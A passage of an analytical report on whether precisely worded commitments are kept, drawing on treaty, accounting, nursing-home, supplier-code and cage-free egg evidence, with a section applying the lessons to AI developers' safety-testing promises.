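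The managerial and enforcement accounts received roughly equal support. An earlier book based on the same database, *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Young and Zürn, 2006), concluded that neither the managerial account nor the argument that states mostly sign shallow treaties explains the pattern of compliance. It gives most weight to incentives, institutional design, the rule of law and whether members see the rules as legitimate.

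### Promises without legal force

Although legal status is only weakly linked to compliance, non-binding promises can still work poorly. In 2010 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined its influence in four high-income countries four years later. Most of the informed people the researchers questioned said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Responses had been similar after eleven months.

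The researchers attribute this to factors that earlier work had linked to effective agreements: whether an agreement fits its members' interests, whether any institution promotes compliance or penalizes departures, and whether strong groups campaign for it. A binding treaty could also lack any of these. The study had no binding or more precise version of the code for comparison, so it can't show that the code's voluntary status was the cause.

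Binding rules can also have weak monitoring. The International Health Regulations legally require countries to prepare for and report disease outbreaks, but the main check on compliance is a yearly self-assessment. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) notes that critics routinely challenge the reliability of these self-assessments because countries can manipulate them. We can't infer from the regulations' legal status or weak monitoring how precisely they describe what a country must do.

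### A review of 224 studies

The broadest evidence is about whether treaties achieve anything. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize a 2022 review that examined 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

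The reviewers also examined four features that negotiators can add to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with greater effects. Precision was not among the four, so the review is not evidence for or against the effectiveness of precise wording.

The result for transparency may not conflict with the tanker study, where visible equipment was a great advantage. A transparency clause may only require governments to report on themselves, whereas the tanker rule let inspectors board a ship and check its equipment. The tanker rule also carried a penalty, since ports could detain the ship. And an average across a whole field of treaties can hide large differences between rules in the same treaty, as MARPOL shows.

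Selection could still make enforcement clauses look more effective than they are, if the governments willing to accept sanctions are the ones that expect to comply. Human rights treaties may have the opposite problem. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) quotes the suggestion that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, signing doesn't screen out the governments least likely to comply.

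Comparing countries that ratified a treaty with countries that didn't can also understate what the treaty achieved. Simmons points out that countries may adopt a treaty's norms without ratifying it.

None of these studies compares a precise and a vague version of the same duty. The table shows what each of them varied instead.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Result | Was selection handled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
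| Mitchell | Type of rule, and with it monitoring and penalties; both rules precise | Compliance with tanker rules | Much higher for equipment than for discharges | Largely: same countries and years |
| Morrow, on clarity | How clearly an act broke the law | Strength of the enemy's response | Stronger for clear breaches only without joint ratification; few disputed cases with it | No |
| Morrow, on ratification | Legal status | Compliance and retaliation | Stronger reciprocity if both ratified; more restraint by democracies that ratified | No |
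| Breitmeier and colleagues, on content | Depth and density of rules | Expert ratings of compliance | Association of 0.40 | Partly: some differences between problems and regimes |
| Breitmeier and colleagues, on legal status | Whether rules were binding | Expert ratings of compliance | Association of 0.05 | Partly, in the same way |
| *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* | Nothing: one voluntary code | Reported policy change | Most informants saw no significant change | No comparison group |
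| Poirier and Hoffman | Treaties, and four kinds of clause | Intended effects of treaties | Consistent effects only in trade and finance; elsewhere, only enforcement clauses went with greater effects | Differs between the underlying studies |

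## Can a precise rule be obeyed while its purpose is defeated?

A tanker owner who installed separate ballast tanks both obeyed the treaty and served its purpose. Many other precise rules are easier to obey without serving their purpose. Chayes and Chayes had this problem in mind when they warned that precision generates loopholes. Lawyers usually discuss it as a choice between rules and standards.

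### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Drivers know in advance how fast they may go, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to check. "Drive safely" is a standard. It names a goal, and someone has to decide afterwards whether a driver doing 60 in heavy rain met it. Schauer calls safety the "background justification" for the speed limit. Lawmakers could enact that justification directly, but they normally turn it into a number for particular roads.

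A numerical limit never fits its purpose exactly. A speed limit can forbid a good driver from doing 80 on an empty motorway at dawn, which may be safe, yet allow the same driver to do 65 in fog, which may be reckless. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive where it forbids harmless conduct and underinclusive where it permits harmful conduct. Underinclusive rules are the ones that people can obey while defeating their purpose. Drivers encounter fog by chance, but a company with good lawyers can deliberately search for gaps in a rule.

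Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules cost more to write because the writer has to work out in advance what people should do. Standards cost more to apply because courts, companies and their advisers do that work later, case by case. The better choice depends largely on how often the same situation comes up.

Suppose a regulator needs $100,000 of research to set an exact limit on a chemical, after which each case costs $100 to judge. A standard of "reasonable care" costs $10,000 to write, but each case then needs $1,000 of expert evidence. With ten cases, the rule costs $101,000 and the standard $20,000. At 100 cases they cost the same, and with a thousand the rule is about five times cheaper. This assumes that the limit stays sensible. If new chemicals make it obsolete every year, the regulator has to pay for the research each time, and 100 cases spread over a decade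 no longer justify a rule.

Kaplow also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can more easily find out what a rule requires before they act. He treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A speed limit is a rule that takes one line, while a judge applying the standard of "reasonable care" may weigh a dozen circumstances.

### A lease at 89.5%

For decades, until 2019, American companies could lease equipment without reporting a debt if the lease stayed under certain limits. A company had to treat a lease like a purchase with borrowed money if the fixed payments, discounted for interest, were worth at least 90% of the equipment's value, or if the lease covered at least 75% of its useful life. Two other tests dealt with leases that let the company become the owner.

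Suppose a company wants a $10 million machine that will last ten years. A leasing firm offers it for seven years, with no option to buy, at $1.75 million a year. The lease is shorter than the limit of 75% of the machine's life, but at 8% interest the payments are worth 91.1% of the machine's value. That is over the 90% limit, so the company would have to report a debt. Its lawyers therefore ask to replace $30,000 of the yearly rent with a charge for each hour the machine runs, because the 90% test ignored charges that depended on use.

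| | Original lease | Redesigned lease |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment per year | $1,750,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Expected charge for use per year | none | $30,000 |
| Value today of the fixed payments | $9.11 million | $8.95 million |
| Share of the machine's value | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Debt on the balance sheet | $9.11 million | none |

The company gets the same machine for the same seven years and expects to pay the same amount. If it has $20 million of other debt and $20 million of equity, its reported debt now equals its equity instead of exceeding it by 46%.

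In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call it creative compliance when someone uses the law to escape its control without breaking it. If a company does this with an accounting rule, a scorer with full access to its books would correctly mark the rule as kept, even though investors would still get a false picture of what the company owed. A factory that shows auditors false time sheets, by contrast, has broken a rule and hidden the breach.

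The boundary can be hard to draw. Cornut St-Pierre's *Investigating legal consciousness through the technical work of elite lawyers* describes a similar disagreement about tax avoidance, which some people regard as ordinary planning and others group with fraud.

A standard would have made the lease harder to redesign. International accounting rules at the time required companies to report a debt if a lease transferred "substantially all" the risks and rewards of owning the equipment, and moving $30,000 from one kind of payment to another hardly changes who bears those risks and rewards. But a company could still argue about what "substantially all" meant, and an auditor would have to be willing to disagree. The American rule-makers eventually put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, replacing the 90% threshold for whether a lease appears there with a twelve-month one.

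### What auditors and finance chiefs do

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms about clients who seemed to be manipulating their reported earnings. The auditors described 515 cases. Managers tended to structure transactions around a standard when it was precise, as in the lease example. When the standard was imprecise, they more often manipulated earnings without restructuring transactions, which a manager can do, for example, by choosing a convenient estimate of how many customers won't pay.

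Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when the manipulation suited the standard, as when a company structured a transaction around a precise rule or made an optimistic estimate under a vague one. This makes sense because an auditor has no rule to cite against a lease at 89.5% and can't easily prove an optimistic estimate wrong. So the precision of a standard affects which kind of manipulation it leaves open.

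The survey can't show which kind of standard leads to more manipulation overall. The auditors reported cases they remembered, so deceptions that fooled them are missing, and nobody counted the occasions when a manager could have manipulated earnings and didn't.

In two experiments described in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) had chief financial officers apply either a more precise or a less precise standard and decide how to report. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company, and they agreed with one another more.

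This is some of the most direct evidence that precise wording can make conduct worse. The researchers chose the standards, so selection can't explain the result. A likely explanation is that an officer with an exact threshold can show the 90% test to anyone who asks about the lease, whereas one who applied a broad standard has to defend a judgement.

Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. A strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the more precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. This is evidence against the view that a vague standard works only under a strict supervisor. But real finance chiefs also answer to outside auditors, regulators and courts, and those in the study may have had these in mind regardless of the committee's strength. The decisions were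 also hypothetical, so participants could neither earn a bonus nor go to prison for reporting aggressively.

### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that nursing home inspectors applied exact rules inconsistently, although people often defend such rules as a way to make inspections consistent.

After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes in 1987. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment. By 1986, American inspectors had to check more than 500 federal standards, and most had over a thousand to check once state regulations were included. When the Braithwaites began their research, the Australian list embarrassed them, and they assumed nobody could rate a "homelike environment" consistently.

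They tested this in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A senior nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. Each side then rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. On the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes. On the total score for a home, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Braithwaites compared this with earlier American studies:

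| American study | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 88%, because the American figures cover only deficiencies, while the Australian ones also count the cases where both sides were satisfied. If two teams each check 500 standards in 20 homes and disagree about 402 of 437 deficiencies, they disagree on 92% of the deficiencies but agree on 96% of all their ratings. The Australian result is stronger than this suggests, because the nurse and the official team agreed about as often on bad ratings as on good ones. Timing may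 explain some of the gap, since the lowest American figures come from inspections on different days, and the homes could have fixed problems in between. In Wisconsin and Tennessee, however, the second team found more deficiencies than the first.

The Braithwaites base their main explanation on watching 103 inspections in the two countries. Australian teams could keep 31 standards in mind, discuss the evidence on each, and go back for more evidence if they needed it. American teams couldn't do this with a thousand standards. When they noticed something wrong, they looked for a regulation to cite it under, and the team leader marked all the other standards as met without checking them. An inspector in the Midwest said of the state regulations, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." Lawmakers had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list let inspectors choose which rules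 to enforce.

This counts against long codes more clearly than against exact wording. In a Wisconsin pilot study, two-person teams used only 11 criteria to judge the quality of care and reached a reliability of 0.78. Nobody tried a list of 31 exact rules, which might also have done well.

The evidence on creative compliance applies more specifically to exact rules. The Braithwaites report that if inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the number. Administrators said they kept records to match whatever inspectors were instructed to look for. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one said. Australian managers had no such instructions to study, so they had to think about what inspectors might find when they talked to residents.

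Exact rules also prohibited harmless conduct. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms with a shared toilet, which was against the regulations. Neither could use the toilet, and moving would have upset them both, so the inspector ignored the breach but warned the managers that a colleague might not.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that their claim about consistency "may simply not be true", because all the samples were small and every study had flaws. They also suspected that inspectors in different Australian states would disagree more. Inspectors can also agree because they have missed the same thing. American inspectors had to observe staff giving out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors made no such check on their first visit and consistently overlooked the problem, which is a good argument for at least one exact rule.

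The study compared inspectors with each other, which is relevant to whether outsiders can recognise a breach but doesn't measure how many breaches there were. Even perfect consistency among the inspectors wouldn't show that the Australian homes treated residents better.

### A standard needs a judge

The Australian standards were vague, but nursing homes could not decide for themselves what the standards meant. Government, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together, and 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on their meaning. Inspectors could walk into any room and talk to the residents. They had to give managers reasons for their ratings, and if a home appealed against enforcement, a review panel saw the inspectors' worksheets.

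Without inspectors, a promise to provide a homelike environment means whatever the owner finds affordable. The owner also knows far more than outsiders about what improvements would cost, and can always say that doing more would be unreasonable. Defenders of exact rules also worry about harsh judges, because under a standard a company may learn only after acting that a regulator thinks it did too little.

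A UK government review found that regulators rarely use rules or goals in pure form. They may attach guidelines or "safe harbours" (actions that automatically count as compliance) to a goal, or add exceptions to a rule. The review also found little systematic research comparing the two approaches. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, goes further and argues that a complex system of regulation can't fairly be described as "rules-based" or "principles-based" at all. This mixing is a good reason to trust experiments that vary one standard more than comparisons between whole countries.

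John Braithwaite argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that rules give certainty when the conduct the law regulates is simple and stable. He argues that principles do better when the conduct is complex and changing, because people keep finding new arrangements that the rules don't cover, and each new rule creates another boundary to plan around.

A companion paper, *Making tax law more certain*, proposes that the legislature make a few broad principles binding, including one against tax avoidance, and add detailed rules for common transactions. The rules would only be examples of how the principles apply, so a principle would override any rule that conflicted with it. Under a law like this, the company with the redesigned lease could not rely on having stayed below 90%. But the scheme depends on judges enforcing the principle over the rule, and the paper considers what to do if they go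 back to favouring rules.

### Which description fits AI testing?

Some promises by AI developers are simple and stable, such as publishing test results before a release or telling a regulator about an accident within fifteen days. Whether a company kept these promises doesn't depend on how the technology works. Exact wording suits them, and a promise of "timely" publication would only give the company room to delay.

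Deciding whether a model is dangerous is complex, and the answer changes with each generation of models. Breedon, in a commentary for the law firm Gowling WLG, lists AI among the fields where regulators often turn to principles because detailed rules may be impractical, though he warns that badly designed principles create uncertainty and inconsistency. Karnofsky's tripwire, a model that gives a malicious person a "substantial" chance of making a catastrophic weapon, is a standard, which developers turn into something like a rule when they choose a test and a passing score.

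The result can be as easy to get around as the 90% test. Suppose a developer promises strict safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 60% of a fixed set of 200 biology questions. A new model scores 61%. The developer drops a few textbooks from the training data and retrains the model, which then scores 59%. The model may be almost as useful to a poisoner as before, but the promise no longer requires the safeguards. If the promise doesn't say which version to test, the developer could also run the questions before the last stage of training.

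More exact wording can close these gaps one at a time, by specifying the model's version, the tools it may use and the number of attempts. The American nursing-home code grew in much the same way, as one broad standard became two and each of those became three. Tests also go out of date, and if a developer has to rewrite a detailed procedure for every model, it loses the main saving that Kaplow attributes to rules. Letting outside testers keep the questions secret helps more, because the developer can't aim for 59% on a test it hasn't seen.

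Braithwaite's proposal would make the tripwire itself binding and treat the test score as evidence. A developer whose model scored 59% would still need safeguards if there were other signs of danger. That seems the better design for capability testing, but in a voluntary framework the company would usually judge those signs itself, and a company in a hurry to launch will be tempted to find them unconvincing. Without an outside judge, a crude threshold may be safer, since getting around it at least takes some effort.

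A developer that wants others to trust a loosely worded danger level could be exact about who applies it. It could name an outside group, promise it access to the finished model six weeks before release, and agree to publish the group's verdict unedited. The group would need enough staff and expertise to disagree with the company, and the power to delay a release.

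## Do detailed supplier codes change conditions in factories?

Clothing brands have long required their suppliers to accept detailed codes of conduct, which set out how factories must treat their workers. The brands send inspectors to check that factories comply. All of a brand's suppliers get the same code, so a reluctant factory can't choose looser wording.

### How a code works

Some clauses in a supplier code set numerical limits, such as maximum overtime hours or a minimum age for workers. Others state a principle, such as freedom of association, which includes the right to form or join a trade union.

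*Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) describes how the American retailer Gap Inc. checks whether suppliers follow its code. Where the code and local law differ, a supplier must follow the stricter of the two. Auditors visit each factory once a year for one or two days. They inspect fire exits and ventilation, compare payroll records with the legal standards, and interview managers and between five and fifty workers.

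The auditors check for more than 700 categories of violation, a list about as long as the American nursing-home regulations. Minor problems with exit routes were the most common, at 43%, compared with 15% for serious overtime violations and 4% for verbal abuse. A computer deducts points for each violation, based on how serious it is and whether auditors had found it before. A factory fails if its score falls below a fixed threshold. Gap also gives the factory a plan with steps and deadlines for correcting each violation.

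Exact rules and repeated audits don't seem to be enough to improve factory conditions. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards*, studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. They found that monitoring alone achieved little, but that conditions improved considerably where factories also got help scheduling work and raising quality. This makes sense because a factory that plans badly will often need overtime to catch up, whatever limit the code sets. However, Nike may have given this help to the more promising factories, which would make the help look more effective than it was.

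### Fire exits and trade unions

The Ethical Trading Initiative (ETI) is an alliance of companies, trade unions and campaign groups with a shared code of nine provisions. Barrientos and Smith (2006), in *The ETI code of labour practice*, traced the code's effects through the supply chains of 11 member companies, including chains for South African fruit, Indian and Vietnamese clothing, British vegetables and Costa Rican bananas. They and their partners interviewed more than 400 workers at 23 sites.

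Health and safety improved the most, with changes such as better fire precautions and safer use of chemicals. Most sites also reduced working hours, employed fewer children, and made progress on paying the minimum wage and providing insurance and pensions. Freedom of association, discrimination, harsh treatment and the use of insecure contracts changed less, and serious problems often remained. Permanent workers benefited more than migrant and contract workers, some of whom were worse off.

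*Private regulation and trade union rights* reports the same pattern in other research. According to the article, codes may improve outcome standards, such as safety and working hours, but have had little effect on process rights, such as the right to bargain collectively.

One reason is that auditors can see or count most outcomes. An auditor can find a locked fire exit in minutes, but a worker who fears dismissal for joining a union may not mention it in an interview at the factory. Amengual and Distelhorst also say that audits are poorly suited to detecting violations of union rights. More precise wording would help only a little, because even if a code forbade managers to dismiss anyone for joining a union, an auditor would struggle to establish why a particular worker had lost her job.

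The measurable part of a promise can displace the rest, as the example of wages shows. The ETI code calls for a living wage, meaning enough to live on, but Barrientos and Smith's example of progress is payment of the legal minimum wage. An auditor can compare a payslip with the legal minimum, whereas people can disagree about how much a family needs.

Barrientos and Smith had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that more progressive suppliers may have been more likely to take part and that researchers can rarely trace a change to one company or code. The contrast between clauses is more convincing than the overall improvement, because all the clauses applied at the same sites. However, some of the weaker results may reflect how hard the problem was, since buying gloves and fire extinguishers is much cheaper than accepting a union that will ask for higher pay.

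Factories also differ in how closely they follow the code. In *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices*, Bird, Short and Toffel examined audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries. Practice matched the code less closely in factories with strong productivity incentives, such as pay for each piece sewn. It matched more closely in factories that had a union or a certified management system, and the two reinforced each other. The link with certification may exist only because well-run factories are more likely to seek it. Codes have done least to put into practice the right to form unions. If unions do help, upholding that right could have improved compliance with the other clauses.

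### What happens when a factory fails

In mid-2016, Gap changed the consequences of failing an audit but kept most of its rules. Before then, it gave failing factories more attention and technical help and rarely dropped them. Afterward, its purchasing managers also warned these factories that they could lose Gap's business. Factories usually got a second chance, but Gap dropped many more of those that failed twice in a row.

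Amengual and Distelhorst used repeated audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries to measure the effect of failing an audit in each period. Suppose the pass mark is 70. Factories that score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but only those that score 69 fail. If the factories that failed do better at the next audit than those that passed, the failing grade is the likely cause.

Under the cooperative approach, failing an audit had almost no effect on the next one. Once Gap threatened to withdraw its business, failing raised the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and reduced the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. The definitions of most violations had stayed the same, so more exact wording can't explain why failing began to have an effect. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, reports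 that factories improved most if they faced strong competition or had supplied Gap for longer. A long-standing supplier probably has more to lose if Gap withdraws its business.

The study measures only what a failing grade added, and only for factories close to the threshold. Factories that narrowly passed had to follow the same code and also got a plan for correcting violations, so the near-zero result doesn't show that the code itself had no effect.

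A threat also gives factories a stronger reason to hide violations. The results held up in audits by Better Work, an independent programme run by two international agencies, so lenient grading by Gap's own staff probably doesn't explain them. But convincing false time sheets could deceive both Gap's auditors and Better Work's.

### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Under pressure to act together, Western brands formed two programmes to make their suppliers' factories safer. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) describes how the programmes differed.

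European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions and agreed to legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to join because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause. They instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 member companies and covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers.

The Alliance inspected factory buildings and gave each factory a list of repairs. A factory that made too little progress could lose the business of all 29 companies at once, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in about five and a half years. Even so, repairs took a long time. Boudreau began visiting the factories in her study in January 2017, and only a quarter of them had completed at least 90% of their required repairs when she first visited.

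The main difference between the programmes was what happened if a brand broke its promise. Both penalised factory owners who put off repairs. But the Alliance left the companies to police one another, while under the Accord a brand could face arbitration, for example if it kept buying from a dangerous factory because the clothes were cheap.

Comparing repair rates would be a poor test of arbitration, because the companies chose which programme to join. Those that objected to arbitration may also have been less willing to spend on safety, or more afraid of lawsuits. The same selection problem makes it hard to measure the effect of signing the IMF's Article VIII.

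The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had agreed from the start. Twenty-two of the 29 companies joined a successor called Nirapon, which was still operating in mid-2023.

### The safety-committee experiment

After the collapse, Bangladesh also changed its labor law to require a safety committee in every factory with at least 50 workers. Factory owners resisted, and the government took more than two years to issue the detailed rules. Each committee must have six to twelve members, with equal numbers of workers and managers, and must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter.

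Many factories ignored the law. By mid-2017, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under direct government supervision had formed a committee, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty.

Boudreau tested what enforcement would add by working with the Alliance, which was about to start enforcing the committee rules in its members' supplier factories. The Alliance could not start in every factory at once, so she randomly chose half of 84 factories to go first. The rest continued under the Alliance's usual monitoring and joined the programme after the study.

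In the first group, four committee members received two days of training, and the committee wrote a detailed schedule of the activities the law required. For six months the factory had to send the Alliance evidence within two or three days of each activity. Factories that repeatedly failed to do so risked suspension. Boudreau's team visited every factory before the programme, about five months later, and again after another four or five months. They interviewed workers, checked documents and inspected the production floor.

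At the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of the others. The table shows the programme's effects at that point in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between factories. Boudreau grouped the factories by how often managers held production meetings with workers, which she used as a sign of good management.

| Outcome | All factories | Better-managed | Worse-managed |
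|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.36 | +0.08 |
| Safety conditions and awareness | +0.14 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.27 |

The gains were modest and mostly in the better-managed factories, although the difference in safety between better- and worse-managed factories could be due to chance. Enforcement did not noticeably reduce wages, employment or productivity. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 16%, but factories recorded slightly more minor injuries. Boudreau thinks workers became more willing to report them, in which case better monitoring again made conditions look worse.

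Both groups of factories were subject to the same law, so its wording can't explain the difference between them. The written schedules made the committees' duties more definite and could have helped, but Boudreau looked for signs that the training or the planning had caused the safety improvements and found none. Close monitoring and the threat of suspension are therefore likelier causes, though the experiment didn't test each part of the programme separately.

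The experiment also shows that an inspector's records can overstate compliance. By the second visit, 36 factories had taken part in the programme. In 13 of them the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, but the Alliance had recorded that it had. In a couple of these cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

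Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the compliance gap between the groups was still 0.21 standard deviations. The safety gap had shrunk to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. This may partly be because the other factories had also improved, perhaps knowing that their turn was coming.

The study was too small and too short to show whether committees prevent deaths, and no deaths occurred in these factories while it ran. The Alliance paid for part of the research but had no right to review or block the results. All but one of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper, when the study began, so the results show how enforcement affects existing committees but not whether it can get a factory to set one up.

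### When orders conflict with the code

Stronger committees did not speed up building repairs, many of which were expensive. Cost is a problem for supplier codes more generally, because the brand that limits working hours also sets the price it pays and the delivery date.

Suppose a factory with 500 workers accepts an order that needs 120,000 hours of sewing. It has four weeks, so each worker must work 60 hours a week, which is the limit in the brand's code. The brand then changes the fabric colour, which delays the start by a week, but keeps the delivery date. Each worker would now have to work 80 hours a week. To stay within the limit, the factory would need 167 more trained workers for three weeks. It could also ask for more time and risk losing the next order, or have its workers do the 80 hours and show the auditor a false record of 60.

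Nike concluded that its own purchasing practices had led to overtime violations in its suppliers' factories, according to Amengual and Distelhorst. Suppliers in every country and industry that Barrientos and Smith studied said that pressure on prices and delivery times limited what they could improve. A South African fruit supplier said that "wages can't be increased" because of price pressure.

A brand could make compliance affordable by giving better factories more business. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) examined whether another clothing and equipment retailer, which had a strong reputation on labor conditions, did this. The retailer dropped the worst factories, but orders did not grow when a factory's conditions improved. If anything, factories whose conditions got worse tended to receive more orders, and they did not seem to be cheaper. The retailer could not easily move orders in response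 to audits because its relationships with suppliers were too inflexible.

AI developers could face a similar conflict inside a single company. If the safety team has promised six weeks of testing and the product team announces a launch in four, wording the promise more exactly won't give the safety team enough time. The company would have to set the launch date by the test schedule and accept the consequences of launching late.

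## Were dated cage-free egg pledges met?

Cage-free egg pledges are a useful test because hundreds of food companies have made almost the same measurable promise, to stop using eggs from caged hens, and most set a target year. Keeping the promise requires a company to change what it buys, whereas a clothing brand that writes a supplier code leaves most of the work to its factories.

Most of the world's laying hens live in cages, often with less floor space per bird than a sheet of paper. Animal welfare groups have pressed food companies to go cage-free, and Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, count more than 2,700 that have agreed. ChickenWatch, a public tracker, lists many promises like "100% cage-free in Mexico by 2025". They differ mainly in the country, the year, and whether they cover only eggs in their shells or also liquid eggs and ingredients.

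### The 92% figure

The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition of animal welfare groups, counts fulfilled cage-free egg pledges every year. Its 2025 report covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier and found that 92% of the pledges had been kept, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025). The rate was 96% in Europe and 77% in North America. Political parties keep only about 61% of their testable election pledges, so the egg figures look like strong support for precise, dated promises.

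Much of the evidence comes from the companies. According to *Tactics In Practice*, a guide from Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Campaigners check this against company reports, ask suppliers or use outside audits. The Open Wing Alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) puts companies that publish nothing in a separate "Not Reporting" category. These companies lower the fulfillment rate even if some of them have switched without announcing it.

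The 92% also includes companies that finished late. In the comments on Betts's (2025) post about the report, a reader suggested counting only the pledges that companies met by the end of the deadline year. The reader also noticed that the previous count stopped in April and this one in July, which gave companies three more months. Betts replied that the delay was due to workload and that an April count would also have shown an improvement.

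Withdrawn pledges could distort the rate more. If 92 of 100 companies kept their pledges, but another ten had withdrawn theirs and dropped out of the count, the real rate would be 92 out of 110, or 84%. The 2024 report counted 1,342 policies due by 2023, of which companies had fulfilled 1,199, according to Food Industry Executive (2024). A year later the total should have grown as more pledges came due, but it had fallen to 1,147, with about 1,055 (92%) fulfilled. Deleting withdrawn pledges can't explain the whole drop, because the number of fulfilled pledges fell too. A likelier explanation is that one report counted policies and the other counted companies, since a company can have separate policies for different countries. Neither total shows how withdrawn or rescheduled pledges were counted.

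Finally, the count gives every company the same weight. A Brazilian bakery counts as much as Walmart, which accounted for a quarter of all food sold in the United States, according to *Walmart Is the Latest Retailer to Make a Cage-Free Egg Vow* (Kell, 2016). Suppose nine companies each buy a million eggs a year and keep their pledges, while a tenth buys 91 million and doesn't keep its pledge. The fulfilment rate is 90%, but only 9% of the eggs are sure to be cage-free.

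### The 2025 deadline

More pledges came due at the end of 2025 than in all earlier years combined. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, wrote that the record so far "bodes well". In 2022, the Open Wing Alliance said it expected companies to fulfil on time every pledge due by 2025.

Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 93% of the pledges due by 2024, but only 64% of all those due by 2025. The 64% includes the earlier pledges, so the share for pledges due in 2025 alone was probably close to a third. It would be about 35% if as many pledges were due in 2025 as in all earlier years, but the exact figure depends on the sizes of the two groups.

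That rate should rise, because some companies had yet to report in February, only two months after the deadline. But the older and newer pledges were worded similarly, so precision can't explain a gap of nearly 60 points. Companies that expected an easy switch may have chosen earlier dates, which would be a selection effect. Others may have copied 2025 from competitors. Faunalytics notes that many companies set their deadlines under campaign pressure or adopted a common benchmark date instead of working out how long they needed. Still, the leading American restaurants and convenience stores that fulfilled their pledges took 6.6 years on average, so a company that promised in 2016 to finish by 2025 had a reasonable amount of time.

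The share of American hens kept cage-free is a way to measure progress without counting companies. One researcher estimated that 75% of hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 to meet all the pledges, Faunalytics reports, but the share was about 46%. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) puts it at 48% in May 2026, up from 10% a decade earlier. By this measure, companies fell well short of their pledges, despite a large shift to cage-free farming.

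In 2026 the Humane League, a campaign group, split its yearly American report into three, on food service, manufacturers and restaurants. Most manufacturers kept their promises, according to its *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026). Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, lists Danone, Hershey and Campbell's among those that did. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed the 2025 deadline and removed their policies.

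Many of the same campaigners also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It is more detailed than a cage-free pledge, with five requirements on space, housing, slaughter, breed and outside verification. Faunalytics reports that companies had fulfilled only 6% of these commitments due by 2025. The low rate probably has causes other than the detail. The commitment is newer, slower-growing breeds cost more to raise, and a company that meets four of the five requirements still counts as having failed. But precise wording clearly wasn't enough to get companies to make an expensive change.

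### What the grocers promised

In April 2016, Walmart pledged to sell only cage-free eggs in its American stores by 2025, but made this conditional on "available supply, affordability and customer demand". The table compares this pledge with similar ones by other grocers. "None mentioned" means that accounts by journalists and campaigners gave no date or condition, though the company's own text may have included one.

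| Grocer | Date | Qualifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
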